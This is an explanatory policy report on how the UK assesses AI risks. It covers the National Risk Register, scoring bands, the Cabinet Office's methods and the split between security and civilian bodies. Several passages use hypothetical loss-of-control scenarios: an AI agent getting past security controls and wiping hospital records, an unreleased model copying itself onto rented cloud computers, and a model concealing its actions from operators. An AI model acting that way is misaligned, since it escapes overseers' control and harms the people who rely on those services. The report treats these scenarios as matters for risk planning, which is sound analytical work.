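# Joint National Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning for AI Across Security and Civilian Domains

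## What are national risk assessment and horizon scanning, and why does AI need both security and civilian input?

A national risk assessment is a government's periodic judgement of the most serious risks to the country, usually based on how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter later, before anyone can score them as risks. Governments have long used both for dangers such as floods, epidemics, terrorism and war. Artificial intelligence is a newer subject, and harder to assess because the relevant knowledge is split between security and civilian bodies. Intelligence and defence bodies study how hostile people might use the technology, while civilian departments study how its spread affects hospitals, banks, jobs and public trust, whether or not anybody means harm.

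### The basic terms

A risk register is a list of assessed risks with an owner for each. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the public register covers 95 risks, from pandemics to interference in democracy, but omits some highly sensitive ones.

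Smaller bodies also keep risk registers. NHS England's *Strategic Risk Register* (2025) lists the risk that the health and care system fails to make use of new technology. The director general for technology and data owns this risk, which currently scores 20 out of 25. Civilian registers include risks of using too little technology, which would look out of place in an assessment of hostile actors.

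The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes intelligence assessments for the prime minister and senior officials, illustrates horizon scanning with the example of identifying and monitoring countries at risk of instability. The AI equivalent would be watching for signs that a model can carry out a whole cyber attack unaided, before anyone uses one that way.

A threat comes from an actor with intent, unlike a hazard such as an accident or a system failure. The 2026 register reflects this difference in two new entries, one for a cyber attack on data infrastructure and one for a disruption of the same infrastructure. The two can look identical to the people who depend on a service. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that ransomware at local councils had cut front-line workers off from the information they need to protect vulnerable people, and that a non-malicious outage has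 equally immediate effects.

Acute risks are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are lasting pressures that build over years. The UK Government names climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI as chronic risks, and requires those responsible for acute risks to show how these pressures contribute to emergencies.

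A lead department is the ministry or agency responsible for assessing a risk and planning for it. For example, the energy ministry leads on a national power outage. Some emergencies are too broad for one ministry. The UK Government said in its update on the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, now co-leads on every risk that would strain the whole system.

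### Two traditions

Intelligence assessment starts with an actor's intentions and capabilities. MI5, the domestic security service, explains in *Threat Levels* that the British authorities set the terrorism threat level by considering the available intelligence, terrorists' capability and intentions, and how soon they might attack. It adds that the information is often fragmentary and that intelligence is only ever likely to reveal part of the picture. The Joint Intelligence Organisation describes analysis as fitting the pieces of a jigsaw together, and assessment as saying what the picture is while some pieces are still missing. Its analysts use both open and secret material, and a committee of senior officials from across government reviews the text, most of which stays classified.

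Civil contingency assessment starts from an event and estimates how likely and how damaging it would be. Officials consider harm to human welfare, essential services and the economy, among other things, and panels from industry, charities, academia and local bodies challenge the results. Much of this work is public. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), is a typical example. Officials publish these assessments because companies, councils and volunteers do much of the preparing and cannot prepare for risks they have not read about. Many different events have the same consequences, so planners can prepare for power cuts or crowded hospitals without knowing who or what will cause them, whereas intelligence analysts have to consider the cause.

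The split is not entirely clean. The national assessment is classified, yet it covers floods as well as terrorism. Some documents are themselves divided. In the London borough of Hillingdon, the public edition of the Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Multi-Agency Community Risk Register* covers only hazards, and the forum keeps the threats in a restricted edition.

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, uses a common national security formula that treats risk as a function of threat (who acts, and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail or be misused) and consequence (what follows when they do). Intelligence agencies know most about threat, while the organisations that run the systems know most about vulnerability and consequence. A skilled attacker facing well-defended targets poses a modest risk, and so does a fragile system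 that nobody wants to attack and that rarely fails on its own. An estimate based on only one side's evidence could therefore be far too high or far too low.

The formula does not clearly cover AI. An accident has no hostile actor, but if an AI system takes harmful actions that no person asked for, it is unclear whether the event counts as a threat or a hazard. FAS suggests that policymakers first ask whether the relevant actor is a human, a human working with an AI, or an autonomous system. Analysts in the two traditions have not had to ask this about floods or terrorist cells.

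### One capability seen from four places

A software flaw is a mistake in a program's code or settings that can let an outsider in. AI models have become very good at finding such flaws, and in April 2026 the British government wrote to business leaders about it. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* relayed the central finding of AISI, the state body that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). AISI found that models such as Anthropic's Mythos were substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had tested before. Different people would assess what this means for the country quite differently.

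GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, gathers secrets from electronic communications, and security flaws can give it access to them. GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) stated that they do not disclose every flaw they find, because in some cases keeping it secret serves national security better. They decide each case through the Equities Process. Under the test in *The Equities Process*, by IPCO, the office of the commissioner who oversees the process, keeping a flaw secret must bring a clear and overriding national security benefit. The US Government has a similar policy and says it prioritises disclosure unless there is an overriding intelligence, law enforcement or security use. An AI model that finds flaws with little effort gives such an agency more flaws to work with. It also raises the odds that somebody else will find a flaw the agency is keeping secret, which ought to weaken the case for not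 disclosing it.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ responsible for cyber defence. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged that AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws would "highly likely" be the most significant AI development in cyber security. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further. It also expected a divide between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not. The NCSC can describe that divide in general but is less well placed to identify which hospital wards rely on systems that are falling behind.

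Health bodies start with the effect on patient care. In June 2026 NHS England's *Board and executive assurance*, a letter to hospital boards, warned that the operational effects of cyber incidents often last months or years, and asked for exercises to test whether clinicians could cope. The letter does not mention AI. For a hospital that has lost its records, the tools the attacker used are a secondary matter. HTN's *NHSE board places cyber at higher risk* (2026), a health technology news report, says that NHS England's board ranks a cyber incident above a pandemic on its own registers, although the national register treats a pandemic as one of the most serious risks. NHS England says this is because the national register looks at the whole country, while its own scores allow for the preparations it has already made. Two public bodies can therefore rank the same two risks in opposite orders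 without either being wrong.

Financial regulators worry about confidence and contagion. In a joint statement of May 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Bank of England and Treasury said that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber work, and do so faster and at lower cost. They said malicious use would amplify threats to market integrity and financial stability. They told firms to fix flaws more quickly and at larger scale, and to control the operational risks of doing so. Responding to a threat can create a hazard, because a hurried fix can break the system it was meant to protect.

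Pooling the different facts these bodies hold would help, but their interests also conflict. An intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw secret that a hospital would want repaired that day, and a bank that rushes every repair may cause the outage its regulator fears. Someone has to weigh these interests against one another, and evidence from only one side is not enough to do that.

In spring 2026, NHS England made most of its public code private because it feared that AI models such as Mythos would find flaws in it. OECD's *NHS England Restricts Open-Source Code Access Over AI Vulnerability Fears* (2026) recorded the decision as a precaution, with no harm reported. In Digital Health's *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), the security consultant Saif Abed called it a sensible temporary step and asked for a published assessment of the threat that such systems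 pose to the NHS. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's digital unit, disagreed with the decision in a blog post titled "NHS Goes To War Against Open Source". Abed's firm sells security advice, so he has an interest in the request, but it is still fair because outsiders had no public assessment with which to judge a security decision about a public service.

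### Kinds of AI risk, and who holds the evidence

Official lists of AI risks use different headings but repeatedly include misuse by people, malfunction, loss of control over AI systems, and effects on society and the economy. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a 2025 study of 26 long-term risks, covers AI-assisted disinformation, fraud and cyber attack, biased or harmful outputs, lost jobs and a shrinking tax base. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has an AI risk register that spans national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

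Security bodies hold the evidence about who is trying to misuse AI and how, while AISI's tests indicate what a model would let them do. Both are needed to judge whether anyone intends to use a capability and whether their plan would work. Civilian bodies also contribute information about misuse. For its pages on criminal use of AI, the UK Government relied on the Home Office for information about child abuse material and on the Public Sector Fraud Authority for information about fraud.

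The organisations that use AI systems, and their regulators, hold the evidence on malfunction, and it can be thin. The BMJ Group reported on a study in which researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS bodies in England. Of the 14,848 digital health technologies in use there, 70% lacked documented safety assurance and only 17% were fully assured. Those figures cover all kinds of digital tools, not only AI, and missing paperwork doesn't mean that a tool has failed. But a health department would be starting from records like these if it wanted to contribute evidence of AI malfunction to a national assessment.

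Assessors have the least evidence about loss of control. There is no long record of past events, as there is for floods, and no hostile group to watch. Most of the evidence comes from tests by AI companies and AISI. Kanishka Narayan (2026), a DSIT minister, told Parliament that the institute works with both the national security community and companies, which places it between the two traditions.

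Civilian departments are mostly responsible for AI's effects on jobs, fairness and trust. The Department for Education, for instance, reported that repetitive roles in finance and insurance are especially open to automation. But the UK Government also cites GCHQ, an intelligence agency, as a source on bias against vulnerable groups.

How people rank AI risks depends partly on what they think AI is. FAS describes three camps. One regards much of the concern as hype, another sees AI as a powerful but normal technology that institutions will absorb over decades, and the third expects systems that may escape human control. Members of each camp would make quite different recommendations from the same evidence on software flaws. Choosing who takes part in an assessment therefore partly determines its ranking in advance, which is a reason to include a wide range of people and to expect them to disagree.

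### Three degrees of joining

Governments often describe their AI assessments as joint or cross-government. That can mean sharing documents, writing one assessment together, or making one body responsible for the result.

Sharing documents is the loosest arrangement, in which one body completes its own work and passes it on. When the NCSC's 2025 assessment came out, the minister Pat McFadden said "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported. In *Letter to operators of an essential service*, Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, directed companies to the NCSC's advice and linked to AISI's test of Mythos. Sharing documents is quick and protects secret sources, but the recipients get conclusions they had no chance to correct. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed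 as they were. Hospitals and banks know whether their defences are lagging, but they can't add that knowledge to a finished document.

In joint writing, two or more bodies agree on the evidence and the wording. AISI and the NCSC did this on a small scale for a post on how defenders can use AI, which AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced. Joint authorship does not prove that security and civilian bodies worked together, however. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, all financial authorities, issued a joint statement that they described as bringing together existing messages.

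Single ownership means that one body is accountable for the assessment and for what happens next. The Cabinet Office, in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), presents the lead department model as a clear line of accountability. The owner applies the common method and ensures there are response and recovery plans. For AI, DSIT owns a register that covers the full range of risks, but it does not have authority over everything on it. For software flaws, GCHQ still decides what to disclose, NHS England is responsible for its own code, and the financial authorities supervise the banks.

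A government can have any one of these without the others. A department can own an assessment that it wrote alone, from its own evidence. Two bodies can also write an assessment together without either taking on a duty to act. For example, a joint team from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and consulted widely across government, but the UK Government cautioned that the remedies in it are examples and may not represent current policy.

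## How does a national risk assessment score a risk, and where does AI fail to fit?

A department that owns a risk in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) must score it from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. The Cabinet Office plots these scores on a grid and publishes a version of the grid in the National Risk Register. Officials have released many of the rules, and Parliament, engineers and a public inquiry have examined them. This makes it possible to trace an AI risk through the process and see where it doesn't fit.

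### Choosing a risk and writing its scenario

Departments list more risks than the national assessment can hold, so officials first shorten the lists. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released part of an older, undated internal guide with the tests they used. A risk had to count as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or seriously threaten national security. It also had to be a credible possibility within two years. Officials tried to leave out any risk whose consequences closely matched those of a more likely one.

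Leaving out near-duplicates makes sense for planning, since a hospital needs the same generators whether a storm or a hacker cuts the power. But it means AI could make a dozen listed risks more likely without having its own entry. The UK Government says in its 2026 guide to the register that it monitors how AI affects the risks already listed. It gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can make faster, more efficient and easier for newcomers.

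Risks that failed the tests went on a list for later review. One accepted reason for listing a risk was that officials lacked the evidence to assess it. A proposed entry on loss of control over an AI system could have failed for this reason, even if its proposer had shown that the consequences might be severe, because there is little past experience to draw on.

A risk that gets through needs a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after its owner has excluded the highly unlikely ones. Under the old guide, the scenario had to be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on material such as intelligence reports, accurate data or past events. Using the same kind of scenario throughout stops officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber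 Warnings* summarises one of the new scenarios for 2026, in which a sophisticated attacker disrupts one or more shared data centres. Recovery takes days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years.

Agreeing on what to remove from an AI scenario is much harder. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) gives the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Some experts would remove that as far-fetched, while others would consider it fairly mild. Both scores depend on the scenario, so whoever writes it determines much of the result before anyone estimates a probability.

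### Scoring likelihood

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page gives the likelihood bands, and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) adds examples of the impact bands. The table puts the two scales side by side for convenience, but a risk can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, or the reverse.

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
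| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The percentage is the chance that the worst-case scenario happens at least once during the assessment period. The top band starts at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*.

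For hazards such as storms and accidents, departments estimate the percentage from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, they assess the attacker's intent and capability and the vulnerability of the likely targets. They combine these into one percentage using the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment yardstick, a set of standard phrases that each stand for a range of probabilities.

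The phrases intelligence analysts use for likelihood don't match the register's scores well. "Remote chance" means anything from 0 to 5%, which covers scores 1, 2 and 3, while five phrases, from "unlikely" to "almost certain", all fall within score 5. If an analyst reports a remote chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, the department still has to choose between three scores.

The assessment period also differs, at five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones. The UK Government says this is because malicious threats can change much more quickly. An attack and an accident with the same score on the shared grid are therefore not necessarily equally likely in any given year. For example, an attack with a 3% chance of happening in two years scores 3. If the yearly chance stayed the same, it would have a 7.3% chance of happening in five years, which would score 4.

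For most risks this is a small distortion that a careful reader can correct. For AI risks, analysts also have to decide which period to use. If an AI agent wipes a hospital's records while pursuing some other task, nobody intended the harm, which suggests using the five-year period and accident data. But there is hardly any accident data, and the agent may have got past security controls much as a hacker would, which suggests using the methods for attackers. The published method has no rule for such a case.

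### Scoring impact and challenging the scores

Departments score a risk's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials then combine these into an overall score.

The method for combining scores across dimensions matters a great deal. John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the committee behind the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that averaging them did not produce a meaningful number. For example, a risk that scores 5 for human welfare and 0 for everything else averages about 0.7. In the 2026 guide, the UK Government describes the impact score as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the dimensions. This looks like a move away from plain averaging, although the guide gives no formula.

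Scoring a risk by its most severe consequence can understate risks that do moderate damage in several areas at once. AI-made disinformation, for example, might do moderate damage to public trust, policing, the economy and foreign relations. It would score about the same as a risk that did moderate damage to only one of them.

The top score also has no upper limit. It begins at just over 1,000 deaths, so an industrial disaster and the end of civilisation would both score 5 for deaths. Mengesha and colleagues sort AI scenarios into national, globally catastrophic and existential ones, but all three could score 5 on the British scale. The Cabinet Office says scoring focuses mainly on harm within the UK, even for events abroad. This is reasonable for a national plan, but it leaves out much of what worries people about the most extreme AI risks.

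Panels of outside experts then challenge the scores. They point out uncertainties, fill gaps in the evidence and look for inconsistencies. The Cabinet Office says each panel now has an independent chair. The old internal guide named ten expert groups, including ones for cyber attacks, natural hazards and behavioural science, but none for AI. An AI scenario could go to several such panels without any of them being responsible for checking whether the AI model could do what the scenario assumes.

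### What the matrix hides

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in a 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, that such grids can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and can even rank the smaller of two risks above the larger. The British bands allow both errors.

Take two risks that each score 3 for likelihood and 4 for economic cost. One has a 1% chance of costing £1 billion. The other has a chance of almost 5% of costing almost £10 billion. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives the expected loss:

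- 1% × £1 billion = £10 million
- 5% × £10 billion = £500 million

The likelihood band spans a factor of five and the cost band a factor of ten, so two risks in the same cell can differ in expected cost by a factor of 50. The bands for deaths span only about a factor of five, so expected deaths can differ by a factor of about 25.

Ranking can go wrong near the edges of a cell. A 4.9% chance of losing £900 million scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, with an expected loss of about £44 million. A 5.1% chance of losing £110 million scores 4 and 3, so it appears to be the greater risk, but its expected loss is less than £6 million.

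These examples are deliberately extreme, and two risks near the middle of a cell would be much closer. The Cabinet Office defends its scales as a way to show very large differences on one grid, and presents the scores as an aid to comparison and contingency planning. The House of Lords committee reported that Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, cautioned decision makers against judging how much attention a risk deserves directly from its place on the grid. A fiftyfold difference matters a lot to a minister who has the resources to reduce only one of two risks, but not much if both need the same emergency plan.

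The bands are a bigger problem when nobody knows which one is right. If some experts put the likelihood of an AI disaster over the assessment period at 0.1% and others put it at 10%, the lowest estimate scores 1 and the highest scores 4, so the disagreement spans four of the five bands.

Different ways of averaging 0.1% and 10% give different scores. The ordinary average is just over 5%, which scores 4. The geometric average, which suits estimates that differ by large multiples, is 1%, on the line between 2 and 3. If the disaster would cost £10 billion, the expected loss is anywhere from £10 million to £1 billion. An official placing the risk on the grid can defend at least three positions.

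Officials show uncertainty by giving the scores a confidence rating and drawing lines from each dot to mark the plausible range, which can be very wide. For a widespread digital outage, a new entry in 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. On the cost scale alone, that runs from a 1% chance of losing £100 million to a more than 25% chance of losing at least £10 billion, so the expected loss at the top of the range is at least 2,500 times that at the bottom.

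Estimates for the digital outage also spread across the grid, even though the global IT failure of July 2024 provided a recent precedent. More outages, and better records of them, should gradually bring those estimates together. More evidence could also reduce some of the disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from different beliefs about what future systems will be able to do and whether people will be able to control them. Another year of incident reports might leave those who estimate 0.1% and those who estimate 10% about as far apart as before.

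### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence separates the reasons a risk is likely, which a likelihood score alone does not show. In its simplest numerical form, it calculates the expected loss by multiplying the chance of an attempted attack, the chance that the attempt succeeds and the loss if it does. The British method uses much the same components, but it combines intent, capability and vulnerability in the likelihood score and puts consequence in the impact score.

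Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will attack a water company in the next two years, and a 10% chance that the attack will work. The likelihood of a successful attack is 20% × 10%, or 2%, which scores 3. Now suppose that a new AI model doubles the chance of an attempt and triples the chance of success. The likelihood becomes 40% × 30%, or 12%, which is six times higher but raises the score by only one, to 4. A rise from 1.1% to 4.9% would not change the score. The scale is wide enough to compare floods with pandemics, which makes it too coarse to track a risk that might multiply several times between editions.

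AI affects the threat term mainly by giving capability to people who had only intent. If 1,000 people want to carry out an attack and one in 1,000 knows how, there is one capable attacker. If AI raises that share to one in 100, there are ten, although nobody's intentions have changed. This weakens methods that rely on watching known groups, because many of the new attackers will have no record. If an AI system acts harmfully by itself, analysts have no human intent to assess, although they could still test the system's capabilities.

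AI can raise or lower vulnerability because the same models help both attackers and defenders find flaws, and the result depends on who gets to each flaw first. A single national score would hide the divide that the NCSC expects between systems that keep pace and those that do not. Organisations that adopt AI tools may also give attackers a new way in.

Consequences grow when many organisations depend on the same few models, because one fault or successful attack can affect them all at once. According to the guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, the NSRA assessed only single events and did not score scenarios in which several risks occurred together. The infrastructure researcher Jim Hall told the House of Lords committee that 40% of the electricity failures his team tested led to failures in other infrastructure. The UK Government has since been developing a digital version of the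 assessment that lets officials analyse the connections between risks. For it to help with shared AI failures, officials will need good information about which services rely on which models.

Cox also criticised multiplying the terms, in another 2008 article, partly because the formula does not adjust for correlations between them. Attackers prefer weak targets, for example, so threat is often highest where vulnerability is highest. AI may link the terms even more closely, since a single new model can raise the number of capable attackers, the number of flaws they can find and the number of organisations exposed to its failures. Departments that estimate each term separately, from last year's evidence, would probably underestimate the risk.

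### Parliament's objections and the time horizon

The House of Lords committee, which had seen a restricted version of the NSRA, concluded in its December 2021 report that the assessment was too weak to deserve the trust the government placed in it. The committee found that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by at least a factor of ten, particularly for malicious risks, which is enough to change the score unless both ends of the range are below 0.2%. Vallance told the committee that estimating malicious and non-malicious likelihoods differently could skew planning and funding. Hilton warned in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the UK was probably poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

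The committee asked the government to plot impact against vulnerability as well as against likelihood. It also wanted officials to group risks that call for similar responses, using a scheme by the researcher Ortwin Renn. One of Renn's groups, Pythia, is for risks whose likelihood and impact are both highly uncertain. Many AI risks would fit in this group.

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted some of this. Officials would use several scenarios where these reduced uncertainty or called for different responses, update risk assessments continuously, and assess chronic risks, which now include AI, by a separate method. The Cabinet Office promised to show more clearly how assessments accounted for vulnerability, but said only that it would consider focusing on vulnerability more. It also promised to give Renn's groups "due consideration". The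 2026 guide still presents one main grid, which plots impact against likelihood.

The committee also objected to the NSRA's time horizon, which was then two years, although the 2017 public register had used five. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, argued that a shorter period allowed a more nuanced account of each risk. Vallance disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Critics still cite the two-year limit. Mengesha and colleagues write that the NSRA excludes emerging risks beyond two years, or with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000, citing the Lords report and a 2018 article by David Blagden, *The Flawed Promise of National Security Risk Assessment*.

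The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks. In March 2022 the Cabinet Office said that it would assess risks over periods of up to five years where appropriate. It made an exception for malicious risks in particular, because the uncertainty became "unacceptably high beyond 2 years". The registers of 2023, 2025 and 2026 all use five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 reference to risks occurring "within the next two to five years" evidently summarises that split. The assessment period is therefore five years for an AI accident and two for an attack that uses AI.

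The old internal guide set a likelihood floor, generally requiring evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the risk would occur in the next year. The guide misprints this as 0.00001% instead of 0.001%. For attacks, credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability could be used instead. The method descriptions in the later public documents do not mention a floor, and their lowest likelihood band is "under 0.2%", but the classified guidance may still contain one.

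Either way, the floor is probably not what keeps AI risks out. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is about 0.005% over five years, and even the lowest estimate in the earlier example, 0.1%, is 20 times higher. Mengesha and colleagues themselves note that some forecasts put severe AI risks well above the floor. The greater obstacle was that the old guide required evidence for the number. Officials might accept an expert's forecast as evidence, or they might leave the risk on the review list until something happened.

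### Covid-19 and the wrong scenario

The Covid-19 pandemic shows that officials can judge a risk's likelihood well and still get the scenario badly wrong. In the 2017 register, they scored both pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases 4 out of 5 for likelihood. In their influenza scenario, up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. For an emerging disease, a category that included new coronaviruses, they expected several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. The House of Lords committee reported that the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19 by 18 November 2021.

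That is more than 1,600 times the upper figure for an emerging disease, yet well within the range for influenza. Officials had foreseen a disaster of about this size but expected influenza to cause it. The UK Government later argued, reasonably, that any new respiratory infection would probably share characteristics with influenza, so a plan for one would overlap considerably with a plan for the other.

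The overlap turned out to be too small. Mengesha and colleagues point to infection by people without symptoms, which the influenza preparations had not anticipated. Officials had also been warned about other coronaviruses. In 2016 they ran Exercise Alice, based on a large outbreak of MERS, which raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that they faced again in 2020. But Hargreaves told the Lords committee that there had been "absolute consensus" on influenza as the form a pandemic would take, and a challenge panel is of limited use when all its members share the same assumption.

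The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on government response to COVID Inquiry Module* says that the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report highlighted "strategic flaws" in how the UK assessed its risks. The government has since changed its scenarios, which now cover all five routes by which diseases spread, according to the Cabinet Office. The 2026 register includes "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. UKHSA groups the scenarios in its own assessment into seven themes, from respiratory infections to environmental hazards. The government also set up new expert groups to challenge the assumptions behind the scores, and promised to review how the method could give alternative scenarios more prominence.

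For AI, the equivalent of influenza may well be the cyber attack. Officials have studied this danger most closely, and the UK Government uses it as its example in the 2026 guide. Preparing for it is sensible, and some of the preparations would help in other emergencies. They would be less useful if a faulty medical system gave bad advice for months before anyone noticed, or if a model concealed what it was doing from its operators.

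A scenario for an unknown AI incident, modelled on disease X, would probably not work as well. Most pandemics fill hospitals and keep people off work, whatever the germ. AI failures have less in common, so a single scenario with an unknown cause would give departments little to plan around. Several quite different scenarios would be more useful, even if nobody could say which was most likely.

### The engineers' review

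In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the 2019 version of the method, and the Academy made 13 recommendations. *Building resilience* (Royal Academy of Engineering, 2023), which sets out lessons from the review, emphasises scenario design and how one risk depends on another. Its foreword describes how engineers study a system and its parts, consider what could go wrong, and add layers of protection.

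This approach is useful for AI because it starts with the system that relies on the AI rather than the likelihood of failure. A hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first can ask what would happen if the tool failed overnight, or kept running but gave poor answers. It can then work out who would notice and who could take over, without a national estimate of how often such tools fail.

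According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023), the review's findings fed into changes to the 2023 assessment and register. In July 2025 the UK Government said it had begun work with the Academy on a pilot of a different approach, in which officials consider a broader range of scenarios, the impact of each, and how well the country could respond. That description does not include likelihood, so if the pilot works, a department could assess an AI scenario without first having to choose between 0.1% and 10%.

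## How does the United Kingdom combine security and civilian views of AI risk?

British officials split their account of AI risk across four documents. Two are public, and neither of those covers the full range of risks. The broadest of the four is a register that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) compiled before July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department.

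### Four documents and their owners

| Document | Owner | Access | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) | Cabinet Office, with a lead department for each risk | Classified | Not public |
| National Risk Register, January 2025 and 14 July 2026 | Cabinet Office | Public | A chronic risk that can worsen acute ones |
| Chronic Risks Analysis, July 2025 | Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science | Public | A four-page chapter without scores |
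| AI risk register | DSIT, before its break-up | Unpublished | Risks to security, defence, the economy and society, including loss of control |

The Cabinet Office updates the NSRA on a rolling basis, but the public register comes out in editions, so officials could change their view of an AI-related risk months before anyone outside government can read about it. DSIT managed the NSRA risks within its remit through its internal processes, according to a ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament's page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

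Officials built the Chronic Risks Analysis differently because they judged that scores for likelihood and impact work poorly for pressures that last for years and affect whole systems. According to the UK Government, the team first gathered literature and had experts challenge it, then used existing scenarios or held workshops about the future, and finally mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

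The map is the clearest public example of security and civilian concerns in one place. Officials linked AI to two acute risks, a cyber attack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. They also linked it to five other chronic risks, including fraud, disinformation and harm to vulnerable people. In their worked example for businesses, ransomware designed with AI becomes more common and firms try to hire more cyber security staff, but there are too few trained people. A cyber agency could have described the ransomware without help, but it would probably have needed education or employment officials to explain the shortage.

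The AI chapter covers subjects as far apart as energy use and a possible arms race between states, but it omits loss of control, which is a large gap. The closest it comes is a remark that AI may advance faster than safety measures. The analysis is also current only to July 2025, and the government has promised a new one only by the end of the current Parliament.

DSIT's AI risk register includes loss of control, as Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026. The register's breadth makes it the closest thing Britain is known to have to a joint assessment of AI. But Jarvis did not say how DSIT scored the entries, which departments supplied the evidence, or whether each entry had an owner with a duty to act. The register could steer policy if it has scores, departmental evidence and responsible owners, but without them it would be little more than a list of risks.

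### What ministers told Parliament

Jarvis was answering Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, who had asked whether the next edition of the public register would include loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister did not say whether it would, but replied that officials keep all the register's risks under review, that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that DSIT's unpublished register includes loss of control.

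DSIT received several related questions on the same day, and Narayan answered them on 5 March. One question was how the department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Another was which mechanisms coordinate preparation for loss of control across government. Narayan gave identical answers to both, saying that many experts take the possibility seriously, that AISI is researching it, and that a funding scheme called the Alignment Project will distribute up to £27 million for research. The answers did not define loss of control or identify any coordination mechanism.

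Written answers are usually brief and cautious, so this doesn't prove that no mechanism existed. The missing definition is harder to excuse, because Narayan could have quoted an agreed one in a sentence. Without a shared definition, two departments could record different events under the same name, or the same event under different names, and nobody could add up the results.

Seven months later, the Cabinet Office's press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) described loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". That would cover a model that hides its actions from its operators. It probably wouldn't cover a public service that relies so heavily on an AI system that staff can no longer overrule it, which some people would also call a loss of control.

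A third question was about DSIT's assessment of the risks of advanced AI across government. Narayan replied that the government was preparing for very rapid progress that could transform society and national security. But nearly all the specific work Narayan named was on security: the National Security Strategy, and AISI's research on cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and autonomous AI. Narayan did not mention DSIT's AI risk register, which Jarvis had described eight days earlier as covering the economy and society too. Either the register had little influence on how the department described its work, or whoever drafted the answer overlooked it.

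### What the 2026 register changed

The government published the new register on 14 July 2026. Most of the additions concern digital systems. They include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, a disruption of data infrastructure not caused by an attack, and a "digital resilience failure" based on the global IT outage of July 2024. Officials also added interference in the democratic process. Defence Online (2026), a defence trade publication, reports that officials removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies because the UK no longer depends on them much.

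None of the new entries is for AI, which the UK Government still classes as a chronic risk in its guide to the register. But the register now includes more acute risks through which AI could do harm than it did in 2025. An AI-assisted attack on a water company now clearly falls under an entry, as does a faulty update that stops thousands of computers from working, whether or not AI wrote the update.

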